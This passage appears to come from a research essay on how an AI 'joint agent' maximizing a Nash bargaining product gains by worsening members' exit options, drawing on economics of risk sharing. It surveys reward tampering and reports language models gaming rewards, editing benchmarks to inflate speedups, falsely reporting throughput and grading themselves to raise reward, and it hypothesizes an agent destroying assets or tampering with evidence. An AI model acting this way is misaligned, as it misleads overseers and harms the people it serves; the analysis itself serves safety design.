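B gains from the cut unless the agent destroys the full 20 units, but the agent is not simply siding with B, because it would also accept plans that hurt both members. If a plan reduces both exit payoffs to zero and destroys 25 units, each member gets 37.5. A loses 17.5 units and B loses 7.5, yet the score rises from 1,225 to 1,406. The agent divides what is available efficiently for any given pair of exit payoffs, but becomes inefficient when it can also choose those payoffs.

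The joint agent can keep gaining by pushing A's exit payoff below zero. Suppose it lowered that payoff to −90, perhaps by seizing a former member's property and holding the member liable for debts. The Nash product would then be (x + 90)(90 − x), where x is A's share. This is largest at x = 0, which gives a score of 8,100. B would get all 100 units, and A would stay with nothing because leaving would be even worse.

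The joint agent can make exit worse without an openly hostile act. Suppose two production plans each yield 100 units, but one involves dismantling a factory that A would need if it left. The live Nash product is higher under that plan, even though dismantling the factory adds nothing to output.

A believable policy of obstructing former members also lowers A's exit payoff, immediately and without any physical change. This threat is more credible than most if the agent keeps departed members in its Nash product, because its score is then zero after A leaves and obstructing A would not reduce it.

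The members have the opposite incentive, to improve their own exit payoffs, like the parties who arm in the model by Anbarci and colleagues. If A spends 10 units to raise its exit payoff from 20 to 35, the agent would spend almost 15 more to bring it back to 20. The members would then have the same exit payoffs as at the start, but only about 75 units to share instead of 100.

### Kalai-Smorodinsky with recorded or recalculated ideal payoffs

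For the Kalai-Smorodinsky case, the score is again the smallest fraction that any member gets. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) describes a similar rule that balances competing objectives by choosing the Pareto-optimal outcome with the largest minimum "benefit ratio".

The effect of worsening exit depends on the ideal payoffs. When A's exit payoff falls, B's ideal payoff rises, because A would then accept less. In the running example, cutting A's exit payoff from 20 to 0 raises B's ideal payoff from 80 to 100. Each member's greatest possible surplus is now 90, and each gets a surplus of 45. That is still 1/2 of the greatest possible surplus, so the agent gains nothing.

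However, the fraction also doesn't change when the agent destroys output. If the agent destroyed 68 of the 100 units, the remaining 32 would exceed the sum of the original exit payoffs by only 2. Each member's greatest possible surplus would be 2, each would get 1, and the fraction would again be 1/2. So although this agent has no reason to make exit worse, it also has no reason to prefer a productive merger to one that barely exceeds the exit payoffs.

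The designers could make the agent value output by fixing the ideal payoffs at their merger values of 90 and 80, but the agent would then gain from making exit worse. If A's exit payoff falls to zero and each member gets a fraction f of its greatest possible surplus, A gets 90f and B gets 10 + 70f. These add up to 100 when f = 0.5625, up from the original 0.5. A's payoff falls from 55 to 50.6, and B's rises from 45 to 49.4.

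The agent would destroy up to 10 units to achieve this, half as much as under the Nash product. To see why, let b_A be A's recorded ideal payoff. To give A a fraction f, the agent must give it

u_A = (1 − f)e_A + f × b_A.

Each unit cut from e_A therefore saves the agent 1 − f units, or half a unit when f = 1/2. With recorded ideal payoffs, the incentive has the same sign on every frontier, because the cut lets the agent give A less without having to give B more.

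With recalculated ideal payoffs, the cut also raises B's ideal payoff, so B needs more to keep the same fraction. Whether the score rises depends on which effect is larger. Let r₁ be the rate at which B gains when A gives up a little at the chosen outcome, and r₀ the same rate at the point where A gets only its exit payoff. Cutting A's exit payoff by a small unit frees 1 − f units of A's payoff, which are worth (1 − f)r₁ to B. B needs f × r₀ more to keep its fraction. The cut raises the score if

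(1 − f)r₁ > f × r₀.

On a straight frontier the two rates are equal and f is 1/2, so the effects cancel. They also cancel for the pie shared by a risk-neutral and a risk-averse member, where f was 0.618 regardless of A's exit payoff. Other frontiers give different answers. In the table, B's exit payoff is zero except in the running example.

| Frontier | Cut in A's exit payoff | Fraction before | Fraction after |
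|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (running example) | 20 to 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pie with one risk-averse member | 0.2 to 0 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Quarter circle of radius 1 | 0.6 to 0 | 0.643 | 0.707 |
| Lines through (0, 1), (0.8, 0.5) and (1, 0) | 0.4 to 0 | 0.667 | 0.615 |

On the quarter circle, A's exit payoff of 0.6 limits B's ideal payoff to 0.8. A gets 0.857 and B gets 0.515. After A's exit payoff is cut, each gets 0.707. B now needs a larger payoff to reach the same fraction of its ideal, but the frontier is steep near A's original payoff, so B gains a lot for each unit A gives up.

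On the frontier with a corner, the members get 0.8 and 0.5 before the cut and 0.615 each after it. The agent would lose by making A's exit worse, because B gains only 0.625 units for each unit A gives up, which doesn't make up for the rise in B's ideal payoff from 0.75 to 1. This agent would try to bring A's exit payoff to 0.4, since it would gain by raising a lower payoff or reducing a higher one. At 0.6, for example, the fraction is only 0.615.

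An agent whose ideal payoffs are recalculated could also raise its score by removing options that nobody plans to use. In the running example, suppose it removed every division that gives A more than 60 or B more than 50. Each member's greatest possible surplus would fall from 70 to 40, so the fraction of it that each receives at 55 and 45 would rise from 0.5 to 0.875, even though neither would get any more than before.

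### No direct gain with a fixed baseline

With a fixed baseline, the score in the running example is (u_A − 20)(u_B − 10). If the agent cuts A's real exit payoff to zero, neither constant changes and the best possible score stays at 1,225. If making the cut uses up 10 units, the best possible score falls to 30 × 30 = 900, so the agent would refuse. It could still have indirect reasons to discourage departure, for example if a member's work raises everyone's payoff or a participation constraint entitles that member to a larger share.

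If the designers hold the exit payoffs fixed, an agent using Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining no longer gains by making exit worse. But when the frontier is a straight line, the agent will still ignore lost output unless the designers also record the ideal payoffs.

The same reasoning applies to any payoff the designers subtract. If they subtract live deadlock payoffs and use exit payoffs only as floors, the agent gains directly by making deadlock worse.

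### The objection that the disagreement point is a parameter

A game theorist could object that this misuses the Nash formula, because the disagreement point is a parameter of the bargaining problem, not something to optimize. A golfer who persuades her club to raise a hole's par from 4 to 5 improves her score relative to par, but she hasn't played any better. Similarly, a higher Nash product doesn't mean the members are better off if it comes from lowering the disagreement point.

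This is a correct reading of Nash's 1950 theory, and it fits many engineering uses. Garrido-Merchán describes bargaining solutions as ways to turn several objectives into one, given a reference point. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) treats the objectives of an optimization problem as the players and notes that the result depends strongly on the disagreement point, which is a reason to choose that point carefully. But an objective in an optimization problem has no outside option that the optimizer could make worse.

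A joint agent acts in the same world its members would exit into, so it can affect their exits, just as the negotiators Critch describes can affect each other's fallbacks. In Nash's 1953 model of threats, each party cares about its own final payoff, so it wants to weaken the other's position and protect its own. But an agent that maximizes the live Nash product has a reason to weaken every member's position.

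Whether the objection removes the problem depends on how the designers build the agent. They could have it only read the exit payoffs, calculate the Nash division and deliver it. It would then never compare one baseline with another, so it would have no reason to change the baseline.

But a joint agent also has to choose between projects that change both the total and the exit payoffs. Suppose one project produces 100 units and leaves the exit payoffs at 20 for A and 10 for B, while another produces 90 units and cuts A's exit payoff to zero. The Nash solution divides the first total into 55 and 45 and the second into 40 and 50. It doesn't determine which project to choose, and A prefers the first while B prefers the second. The designers need another rule, and an obvious one is to choose the project with the higher Nash product. The products are 1,225 and 1,600, so that rule selects the less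 productive project because it lowers A's exit payoff.

So the objection shows that bargaining theory does not support comparing Nash products across baselines. That is a good reason not to build such an agent, but it is no reason to expect that the agent, once built, would leave the baseline unchanged.

### Comparison with reward tampering

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent may be able to influence how its reward is calculated. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can do this. It may alter the reward function, which is usually a computer program, or the feedback used to train that function. Or it may leave the function intact but feed it misleading information about the world.

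They analyze these cases with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. The agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to the reward. With a live baseline, such a path runs from the agent's actions through A's exit payoff to the score. With a fixed baseline, A's real exit payoff no longer affects the score directly. The recorded number still does, so an agent that could edit the record could raise its score by changing 20 to 0. A fixed baseline therefore works only if the agent cannot or will not change the record.

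*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this research as formally showing that an agent has an incentive to modify a human enforcement process that stands between it and its goal, which is more than Everitt and colleagues claim. Their diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because they show only that one thing may be able to affect another. For the live Nash product, the derivative shows that the incentive does exist, because a lower exit payoff raises the score whenever the other members' surpluses are positive.

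In one of their examples, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Two settings determine whether it gains or loses reward for each kind of object it brings to a goal area, and the agent can change both settings. The user wants only diamonds, but an agent that maximizes the reward it observes will set both kinds of object to earn reward and collect both.

One proposed solution is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its current reward function. A joint agent could similarly score its plans with today's exit payoffs. If those are 20 and 10, a division of 55 and 45 has a Nash product of (55 − 20) × (45 − 10) = 1,225, even if the plan would cut A's exit payoff to zero. The agent therefore gains nothing directly from making A's exit worse.

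But the agent will use the new exit payoffs at its next decision and divide the gains differently. If it anticipates this, it may want to keep the exit payoffs as they are. Suppose A's exit payoff is about to rise from 20 to 40. The agent would then give A 65 and B 35, which scores only 45 × 25 = 1,125 when measured against today's exit payoffs. So it has a reason to prevent A from improving its exit payoff. The score would also be 1,125 if A's exit payoff fell to zero, so the agent has a reason to prevent that too. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores how its future choices will change has no such reason. Their result assumes that the reward function itself cannot affect the world, but an exit payoff can, because it influences whether a member leaves.

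Worsening exit doesn't clearly fit either form of reward tampering. If the designers treat the baseline as part of the reward function, an agent that lowers it is tampering. If they treat exit payoffs as facts about the world, the objective measures them correctly, and the agent has found a real situation that scores too highly. Everitt and colleagues call this second case gaming and exclude it from tampering. They acknowledge that their definition depends on which part of the environment one treats as the reward function.

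Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found both kinds of behaviour in simple grid tasks they adapted for language models. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a tile that gave a reward, without progressing around the course. This is gaming, because the tile really did give the reward. In a task about watering tomatoes, the same model averaged 13.26 in observed reward but 3.41 on a hidden measure of how well it did the task. Çağatan and Zhao consider this gap consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The models were not told the goal of either task, so these results are weak evidence that they would knowingly defeat a goal they understood.

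*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) reports a more controlled test. Two small language models were trained to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models graded themselves, but the reward depended on their accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. Separating the grade from the reward reduced the gap between the average grade and accuracy on summaries from about 0.92 to 0.55.

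The second condition resembles a fixed baseline, because the model still makes an estimate but gains nothing by distorting it. The first resembles a live baseline that the joint agent estimates for itself. That agent could gain by underestimating A's exit payoff, without damaging the exit itself. If it estimated the payoff at zero instead of the true 20, it would score 2,025 and give A 45, which A would still prefer to leaving. The experiment used only two small models and three simple tasks, so it shows that the incentive can affect training but not how strongly a more capable system would respond.

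The closest parallels in form are programming tasks that score a speedup relative to a baseline, which a model can increase by making the baseline slower. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to make a program run four times as fast. The model edits the benchmark, adding 50 milliseconds to the baseline time and reducing the number of test runs. The measured speedup is then 5.1 times, mostly because of these edits. The example is a composite of patterns that recurred across runs. The share of runs with some kind of exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.5.

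*InferenceBench* (2026) points out that a speedup over a baseline has no upper limit, which is also true of the live Nash product if exit payoffs can keep falling. In one run, GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that falsely reported generating 118 million tokens (pieces of text) per second and answered just enough questions correctly to pass the quality check. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), where agents optimize programs for graphics processors, 3.3% of submissions replaced the functions that measured their running time.

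These experiments show that language models sometimes interfere with the measure of their success instead of improving their work, though most runs in Thaman's benchmark and *SOL-ExecBench* showed no detected exploit. None of the experiments involved members who could leave or a system maximizing a bargaining formula. The speedups were also false, so an evaluator could expose them by measuring the running time independently. If a joint agent dismantled A's factory, A's exit payoff would actually fall, and an independent estimate would confirm it. An auditor would therefore have to ask why it fell and whether the agent had a less damaging alternative.

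The damage could also accumulate. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite the code they run in, and warns that later versions inherit any tampering and can build on it. If a joint agent dismantled A's factory this year, A's exit payoff would already be lower when the joint agent made next year's decisions, and A would have less to live on if it left in protest.

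## When costlier exit benefits the members themselves

An agent that maximizes a live Nash product raises its score directly by lowering exit payoffs. But a joint agent can have a reason to make leaving costly even if exit payoffs don't appear in its objective. If the members produce more together than apart, most objectives based on their payoffs score the merger above a breakup, and the merger is more likely to last if leaving is less attractive. Sometimes the members would also be better off if leaving cost more. (Figures in this section are own arithmetic unless the text names a source.)

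### When each member gains by leaving first

Suppose A and B produce 100 units together. Whoever leaves first can get 60, for instance by taking the customers, and the other keeps 10. To keep both members, the joint agent would have to give each 60, or 120 in total. However it divides the 100 units, at least one member gets 50 or less and would do better by leaving. So the merger breaks up and the total falls to 70.

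The exit payoffs add up to more than the merger produces because each is what a member would get by leaving first. Part of the 60 comes at the expense of the member left behind.

Now suppose that whoever leaves must pay a fee of 15. Leaving first is then worth 45, so both members stay and get 50 each, and nobody pays the fee. Without the fee, a member with an even chance of leaving first could expect 35, the average of 60 and 10. The fee therefore raises each member's expected payoff by 15 units.

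The joint agent gains as well. If its designers subtract deadlock payoffs of zero, the Nash product is 50 × 50 = 2,500 when the members stay and 60 × 10 = 600 after a breakup. If the agent simply adds up the payoffs, its score is 100 when they stay and 70 after a breakup. Holding the baseline fixed doesn't remove the agent's incentive to prevent a breakup, because preventing one raises its score even if the baseline never changes.

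However, the agent may value the merger more than its members do. To avoid a score of 600, the agent that maximizes the Nash product would use up to 51 of the 100 units to enforce a higher fee, leaving each member with 24.5. Both members would rather risk a breakup, which gives each of them 35 on average.

### Three countries that cannot hold a pollution agreement together

A merger can also fail when leaving is only slightly better than staying. Vohra and Ray give an example with three countries that can reduce pollution. Their theorem treats threats by groups as limits on the division.

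Country i reduces pollution by zᵢ. Every country benefits from the total reduction, z₁ + z₂ + z₃, but country i alone pays the cost of its own reduction, zᵢ³/(3aᵢ²). The size parameter aᵢ is larger for a country with better technology or a larger population. Countries that cooperate can pay each other, so they can divide their joint gains in any way.

A country acting alone increases its effort until one more unit costs as much as the benefit it receives, which happens at zᵢ = aᵢ. Two cooperating countries take account of the benefit to both, so each increases its effort to √2 × aᵢ. If all three cooperate, each chooses √3 × aᵢ, and their combined payoff is

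2√3 × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) ≈ 3.464 × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃).

If country 1 leaves, the other two still do better by cooperating with each other than by separating. Country 1 can then reduce its own effort while benefiting from theirs, for a payoff of

(2/3)a₁ + √2 × a₂ + √2 × a₃.

The other countries have the same option. To keep all three, the coalition would have to give them at least the sum of these payoffs, which is 2/3 + 2√2 ≈ 3.495 times their combined size. Full cooperation produces only 3.464 times their combined size, which is 0.9% too little. Vohra and Ray show that the result doesn't depend on how the countries differ in size or bargaining weight.

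If every country has a size of 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Each cooperating country | Each country acting alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 3.464 | none | 10.39 |
| Two cooperate | 2.886 | 3.495 | 9.27 |
| None cooperate | none | 2.667 | 8.00 |

The country that leaves gains 0.031, while the other two lose 0.578 each. An exit fee of 0.04, just over 1% of a country's payoff, would prevent the exit.

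The countries might not agree to the fee. If each had an equal chance of being the one outside, it could expect 3.089 without the fee and would gain by accepting it. But a country confident that the other two would cooperate without it could expect 3.495 by staying out, so it would refuse to join, and the exit fee would not apply to it because only countries that have joined can be charged. Vohra and Ray point out that this kind of failure needs at least three parties, because with two, a country that leaves has no remaining coalition to benefit from.

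The other countries' response matters more than the fee. If they stopped cooperating after a departure, the country that left would get 2.667 and would prefer to stay. This happens in Vohra and Ray's example of a cartel of three identical firms, where the other two stop cooperating if one leaves, which removes the reason to leave. A joint agent could deter exit in the same way by committing to stop coordinating the remaining members if anyone left. But carrying out that threat would reduce the payoff of each of the two remaining countries by 0.219, so the commitment would have to be irreversible.

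### Cooperation that anyone can end

Economists have studied what cooperation can survive when no court enforces it and anyone can stop at any time. Their standard case is two households that help each other after bad harvests. A household with a good harvest helps the other now because it expects help later, and if it refuses, the arrangement ends.

*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) gives an example in which equal sharing fails. In each period, a coin toss gives one household the whole harvest and the other nothing. A household's utility is the square root of the share it consumes. Each period's utility counts half as much as the previous period's, so all future periods together count as much as the present one.

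If the households always split the harvest equally, each gets a utility of 0.707 now and another 0.707 from the future, or 1.414 in total. If the lucky household keeps everything, it gets 1 now but must then manage alone, with an average utility of 0.5 per period. Its total is 1.5, so it prefers to end the arrangement.

The households can still share partially. The lucky one can keep 64% and give away 36%, which gives it a utility of 0.8 now and an average of 0.7 in the future. These also add up to 1.5, just enough to keep it from leaving.

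We can describe this as a change in the weights of a joint objective. Suppose a joint agent maximizes w√c + √(1 − c), where c is A's share of the harvest and w is the weight on A's utility relative to B's. Equal weights give each household half. The agent has to raise w to 4/3 to give A its 64% when A has the harvest, and lower w to 3/4 when B has it. A member therefore gains weight when it has a better reason to leave, whereas in Critch's model it gains weight when its beliefs predict events well.

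Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) derived the general rule in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*. Each combination of incomes has a range of weights at which neither household would leave. If the current weight is within that range, it stays the same. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest end of the range, where one household is indifferent between staying and leaving.

The new weight stays the same until someone's participation constraint requires another change, so a brief opportunity to leave can have a lasting effect on the division. In practice, this resembles a loan, in that a household that receives help after a bad harvest gives something back in ordinary years, until one of the households suffers another loss.

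In one of their examples, each household has a 10% chance in every period of losing half its income, and the only penalty for breaking the arrangement is losing future help. The households eventually share all their risk if next period's utility counts for more than 96.5% as much as this period's. They share only part of it if next period's utility counts for between 85.5% and 96.5% as much, and none if it counts for less. In *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1996) proved more generally that efficient arrangements lead to full sharing in the long run if people are patient enough, and always leave some risk unshared if they are not.

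When there are more than two households, the unconstrained ones together give up consumption to keep a constrained one from leaving. In the version Ligon and colleagues estimate, the consumption shares of all unconstrained households fall by the same proportion. The model assumes households leave one at a time. In *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, Bold lets subgroups leave together and finds that what a constrained household receives then also depends on past shocks and on the incomes of other constrained households.

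A direct penalty for leaving, such as a reprimand from the village council, makes more sharing possible. Ligon and colleagues show that high enough penalties can sustain full sharing however impatient the households are. In Kocherlakota's example, a penalty worth 0.086 units of utility would be enough for equal sharing. But the households can get most of the benefit of cooperating without any penalty. Their average utility per period is 0.5 when they don't share at all, 0.700 when they share without a penalty, and would be 0.707 with the penalty.

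The evidence on how much penalties matter is mixed. Ligon and colleagues fitted their model to six years of data on about 35 households in each of three Indian villages. The model explained consumption better than models with full sharing or no sharing. The estimated penalty was equivalent to losing 12% to 21% of consumption in every period when they fitted the model to the level of each household's consumption, but close to zero when they fitted it to changes in households' shares of consumption.

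The version with almost no penalty was much better at explaining how consumption responds to income. In the data, a change in a household's share of village income changed its share of consumption by about 28%, 12% and 13% as much in the three villages. The version with large penalties predicted almost no response. The version with almost no penalty predicted about 12.5%, 12.5% and 13%, which fits two of the villages well, but it also predicted much more inequality than there was. The data therefore don't establish that these villages relied on direct penalties to keep people cooperating.

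### When a better alternative weakens cooperation

Better exits can undermine cooperation. Suppose that in Kocherlakota's example, a compulsory public scheme takes 10% of the harvest from the lucky household and gives it to the unlucky one. A household on its own would then have 90% in a good period and 10% in a bad one. For a lucky household, that is worth 0.949 now and 0.632 from the future, or 1.581 in total.

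Any arrangement in which the lucky household gives away more would be worth less to it, so private sharing stops completely. The unlucky household gets 10% of the harvest instead of the 36% it received before the scheme, and average utility falls from 0.70 to 0.63 per period. The scheme would have to transfer more than 36% to improve on the voluntary arrangement it replaced.

Attanasio and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *Consumption smoothing in island economies*, found that compulsory insurance against shocks that affect a whole community can make people better or worse off when private promises are unenforceable. According to Krueger and Perri (2010), in *Public versus Private Risk Sharing*, whether redistributive taxes improve risk sharing depends crucially on what limits private sharing.

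Mexico's PROGRESA programme provided a test. From 1997 it paid poor rural families, with most of the money conditional on their children attending school. For an evaluation, 320 randomly chosen villages started the programme in May 1998 and another 186 started almost two years later. *Do Public Transfers Crowd Out Private Transfers?* (Albarran and Attanasio, 2002) used data on 23,268 households from late 1998 to compare the help that people in the two groups of villages received from relatives, friends and neighbours.

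Poor households that received private gifts of money got an average of 305 pesos a month in the villages with the programme, 15% less than the 359 pesos in the others. The difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.052). The share of poor households that received any private help was nearly the same in the two groups, at 10.1% and 10.5%.

The comparison is also less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because about a quarter of the eligible households in the programme villages did not receive the payments, and they were not a random group. When Albarran and Attanasio adjusted for this, they estimated that the programme reduced help from friends and relatives, but the estimates were not statistically significant.

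Even a clear fall in private help could have another explanation, since people who give out of kindness may give less to someone who needs less. Albarran and Attanasio (2003), in *Limited Commitment and Crowding out of Private Transfers*, therefore tested predictions that they consider unique to models with unenforceable promises. In their study, public payments displaced more private help in villages where incomes varied less, which fits these models because people with steadier incomes have less to lose if a sharing arrangement ends.

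But weaker private cooperation doesn't necessarily make people worse off. Pavan and Colussi (2008), in *Assessing the Impact of Public Transfers on Private Risk Sharing Arrangements*, calibrated a similar model on villages without PROGRESA and checked its predictions against villages with it. They estimated that the programme displaced 3–10% of private transfers but raised welfare for all households. PROGRESA brought new money into the villages, whereas the scheme in the example above only moved part of the harvest between households. When Pavan and Colussi simulated an insurance scheme that the households funded through an income tax, some households gained and others lost.

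A joint agent that cites such models to justify making exits worse would therefore have to show more than that better exits weaken the merger, because a new outside opportunity might destabilize the merger and still leave every member better off.

### How little a member can be given

A member's exit payoff also limits how badly the merger can treat it. In the model by Ligon and colleagues, a household stays as long as its surplus over managing alone is at least −P, where P is the penalty for leaving. A household may therefore stay even when it does worse than it would alone, which it would not do if there were no penalty.

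In Kocherlakota's example, a penalty of 0.9 would make it possible to give one household a constant 9% of the harvest and the other 91%. The first household would have a utility of 0.3 in every period, less than the 0.5 it would average alone. A penalty of 0.086 is already enough for equal sharing, so raising it further only makes unequal treatment possible.

The same is true of the fee in the first example, where whoever leaves first takes 60 of the 100 units. The table shows the least and the most that one member can receive without either member leaving.

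| Exit fee | Payoff from leaving first | Least a member can get | Most a member can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | no stable division | no stable division |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| 25 | 35 | 35 | 65 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A fee of 10 is just enough to hold the merger together, and it protects the members best because only an equal split is stable at that fee. At any fee above 25, a member could end up with less than the 35 it would expect from a merger without a fee.

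A joint agent can also gain by lowering an exit payoff when the merger is already stable. In the earlier example, where A could leave for 60 and B had nowhere to go, using exit payoffs only as floors gave A 60 and B 40, for a Nash product of 2,400. If the agent cuts A's exit payoff to 50 or less, it can divide the units equally and raise the product to 2,500. The cut moves 10 units from A to B without increasing output. So treating exit payoffs as floors removes the direct incentive to lower them only when the floors don't affect the division.

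### Costs agreed in advance and costs imposed later

Members who want the benefits of costly exit can agree on the cost when they merge. For example, each member can post a bond, which is something of value that it loses if it leaves. Ligon and colleagues discuss this for households that can save. A household with large savings of its own can leave more easily, which weakens the arrangement. But if other households hold part of those savings as a bond, it has a reason to stay. In the first example, A and B could each deposit 15 units at the merger, which would have the same effect as the exit fee.

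A bond works against the reserve that members might hold back to keep a meaningful exit payoff. Members could use both by depositing enough to discourage hasty departures and keeping the rest of their reserves out of the joint agent's reach.

When the members set the exit cost in advance, each can refuse to merge on those terms if it has a better alternative. Suppose again that A could leave for 60 and B has nowhere to go. With a fee of 15, A would get 45 by leaving, and the agent would give each member 50. If someone proposed this fee before the merger, A would refuse, because it could get 60 without merging. If the agent imposed the fee afterwards, A's payoff would fall from 60 to 50, but A would still stay because leaving would give it only 45.

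An agent that sets the fee later also has little reason to stop at the smallest one that works. In the first example, a fee of 15 keeps the merger stable only while it produces at least 90 units, since each member needs 45 to stay. A fee of 40 would keep it stable down to 40 units. The agent could present the increase as a precaution against bad years, but the higher fee would also lower each member's guaranteed minimum from 45 to 20.

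Members who set the fee themselves can instead base it on the harm a departure causes. In the first example, when A leaves, B's payoff falls from 50 to 10. A fee of 40, paid to B, would compensate B in full, so A would leave only if it gained more than B lost. Suppose A finds an opportunity worth 95 elsewhere. It could pay B 40 and keep 55, so both would have at least as much as before and the total would rise to 105. A fee of 60 would reduce A's payoff from leaving to 35, so A would stay and the members would miss this gain. The members would still need to write minimum shares into the agreement, because otherwise a fee of 40 would let the agent give either of them as little as 20.

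Requiring members to agree to an exit fee in advance gives less protection to a member with poor alternatives. If the alternative to merging is a war that B expects to lose, B may accept almost any fee. Its consent then shows only that it preferred the merger to the war, and the fee could later keep it in an arrangement that gives it very little.

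## Ways to remove the incentive to worsen exit

A joint agent can gain from a worse exit directly, if exit payoffs affect its score or the division, or indirectly, if a worse exit keeps members in a merger that it scores above a breakup. Six designs could weaken one or both incentives. We test each on the running example, where A and B share 100 units and could get 20 and 10 by leaving. (Figures in this section are own arithmetic unless the text names a source.)

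The obvious remedy, which is not among the six, is to subtract a penalty from the agent's score whenever it lowers an exit payoff. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which studies how to build an agent that lets its programmers correct it or shut it down, objects to penalties of this kind. If such an agent is penalized for deceiving its programmers but would still gain from misleading them, it has a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for them. Similarly, a joint agent that is penalized for dismantling A's factory could let the road to it decay instead.

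### Recording the baseline at the merger

Recording 20 and 10 as the disagreement payoffs removes the direct incentive to worsen exit, and so does using a weighted sum with recorded weights.

But a fixed share may not keep a member whose exit payoff rises. If A's real exit payoff rises to 60, A leaves and B's payoff falls from 45 to 10. A participation constraint would keep A by raising its share from 55 to 60, but this would leave B with 40 and lower the score from 1,225 to 1,200.

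The constraint brings back a small incentive to worsen A's exit, because the agent could return to a split of 55 and 45 if A's exit payoff fell to 55 or less. It would destroy up to 0.7 units of output to lower the payoff that far. With a live baseline of 60 and 10, it would destroy up to 60 units to cut A's exit payoff to zero. But if the agreement forced the agent to keep A's share at 55, it would lose its whole score when A left, so it would have a much stronger reason to interfere.

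The members could also renegotiate every ten years and record their new exit payoffs each time. With exit payoffs of 60 for A and 10 for B, A would get 75 and B would get 25. But if the agent's later scores use the new baseline, it gains by lowering exit payoffs before each renegotiation, just as it does with a live baseline. It can do this years ahead, since a factory it dismantles in the second year will still be gone in the tenth.

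If the agent instead judged the future by the old baseline, it would want to keep exit payoffs where they were, as would the agent that scores plans with today's exit payoffs. If A's exit payoff rose to 60, the renegotiated division of 75 and 25 would score only 55 × 15 = 825 on the old baseline, so the agent would give up to 12.5 units to prevent the rise.

### Renegotiating or voiding an early agreement

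Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains what parties lose by waiting to settle the terms of a deal. It considers deals made before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress becomes much faster. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources. Each country would prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to this gamble, so a deal creates a surplus of 9,800 units. If one country's chance of winning rises to 90%, the surplus falls to 6,016 units, and at 99% it falls to 879.

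Under the Nash solution, the countries would get 5,000 units each if they settled when each had an even chance of winning. If the American chance then rose to 90% and they renegotiated, the United States would get about 8,850 and China about 1,150. A fixed baseline therefore insures both countries against becoming the weaker one, and renegotiation removes much of that insurance.

Forethought still sees a case for deals that expire. A first agreement could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, which would limit the harm if its terms were bad. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. But parties that expect to renegotiate may race to strengthen their bargaining positions, and the original deal may break down. If the parties have merged, their joint agent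 may also be acting to change those positions.

Parties could also void a deal that one of them seriously misjudged. Courts already release people from contracts for duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests wider grounds for early deals over future resources. For example, the parties could agree to cancel their deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, judges that the deal was poorly conceived. The difficulty is who should decide, by what standard, and how to tell a real mistake from regret about the outcome.

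In the running example, a rise in A's exit payoff from 20 to 60 would not be grounds for voiding the merger if nobody could have foreseen it. But suppose B's exit payoff was really 10, and B got 60 of the 100 units by claiming it was 40. A could ask the adjudicator to void those terms because the claim was false when B made it. The joint agent cannot change that fact by damaging B's exit later. It could still tamper with the evidence, and it would have a reason to, because it would score zero if the adjudicator dissolved the merger and the members got the exit payoffs on record. So the joint agent should not be the adjudicator.

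If the members negotiate new terms from their current exit payoffs after a deal is voided, an agent whose score will use those payoffs gains from lowering them whenever it expects the deal to fail.

### Counting exit payoffs as if the agent had not acted

A live baseline could leave out the agent's own influence by subtracting what A could have got by leaving if the agent had done nothing or had followed some harmless default policy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for this. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. Its main example is the preferences of a recommendation system's users. The system can get more clicks by making its users more predictable, and nobody wants to specify which preferences they should have.

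A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the agent calculates the reward it would receive if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action. If a is the joint agent's plan and a₀ is the default, the live Nash product becomes

(u_A(a) − e_A(a₀)) × (u_B(a) − e_B(a₀)).

If the agent cuts A's exit payoff from 20 to 0, it still subtracts 20, because A would have had 20 under the default, and its best score remains 1,225. If A's exit payoff rises to 60 for reasons unrelated to the agent, the agent subtracts 60 and gives A 75, so this baseline adjusts to outside changes.

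This formula removes the direct incentive. To remove the indirect one, the agent must also use the default exit payoffs when it predicts who will leave. In the earlier example where the first member to leave gets 60 of the 100 units, an exit fee of 15 keeps both members in the merger. An agent that uses the default payoffs predicts that someone will leave despite the fee, so it has no reason to impose one. Members who would benefit from a fee would have to agree on it in advance.

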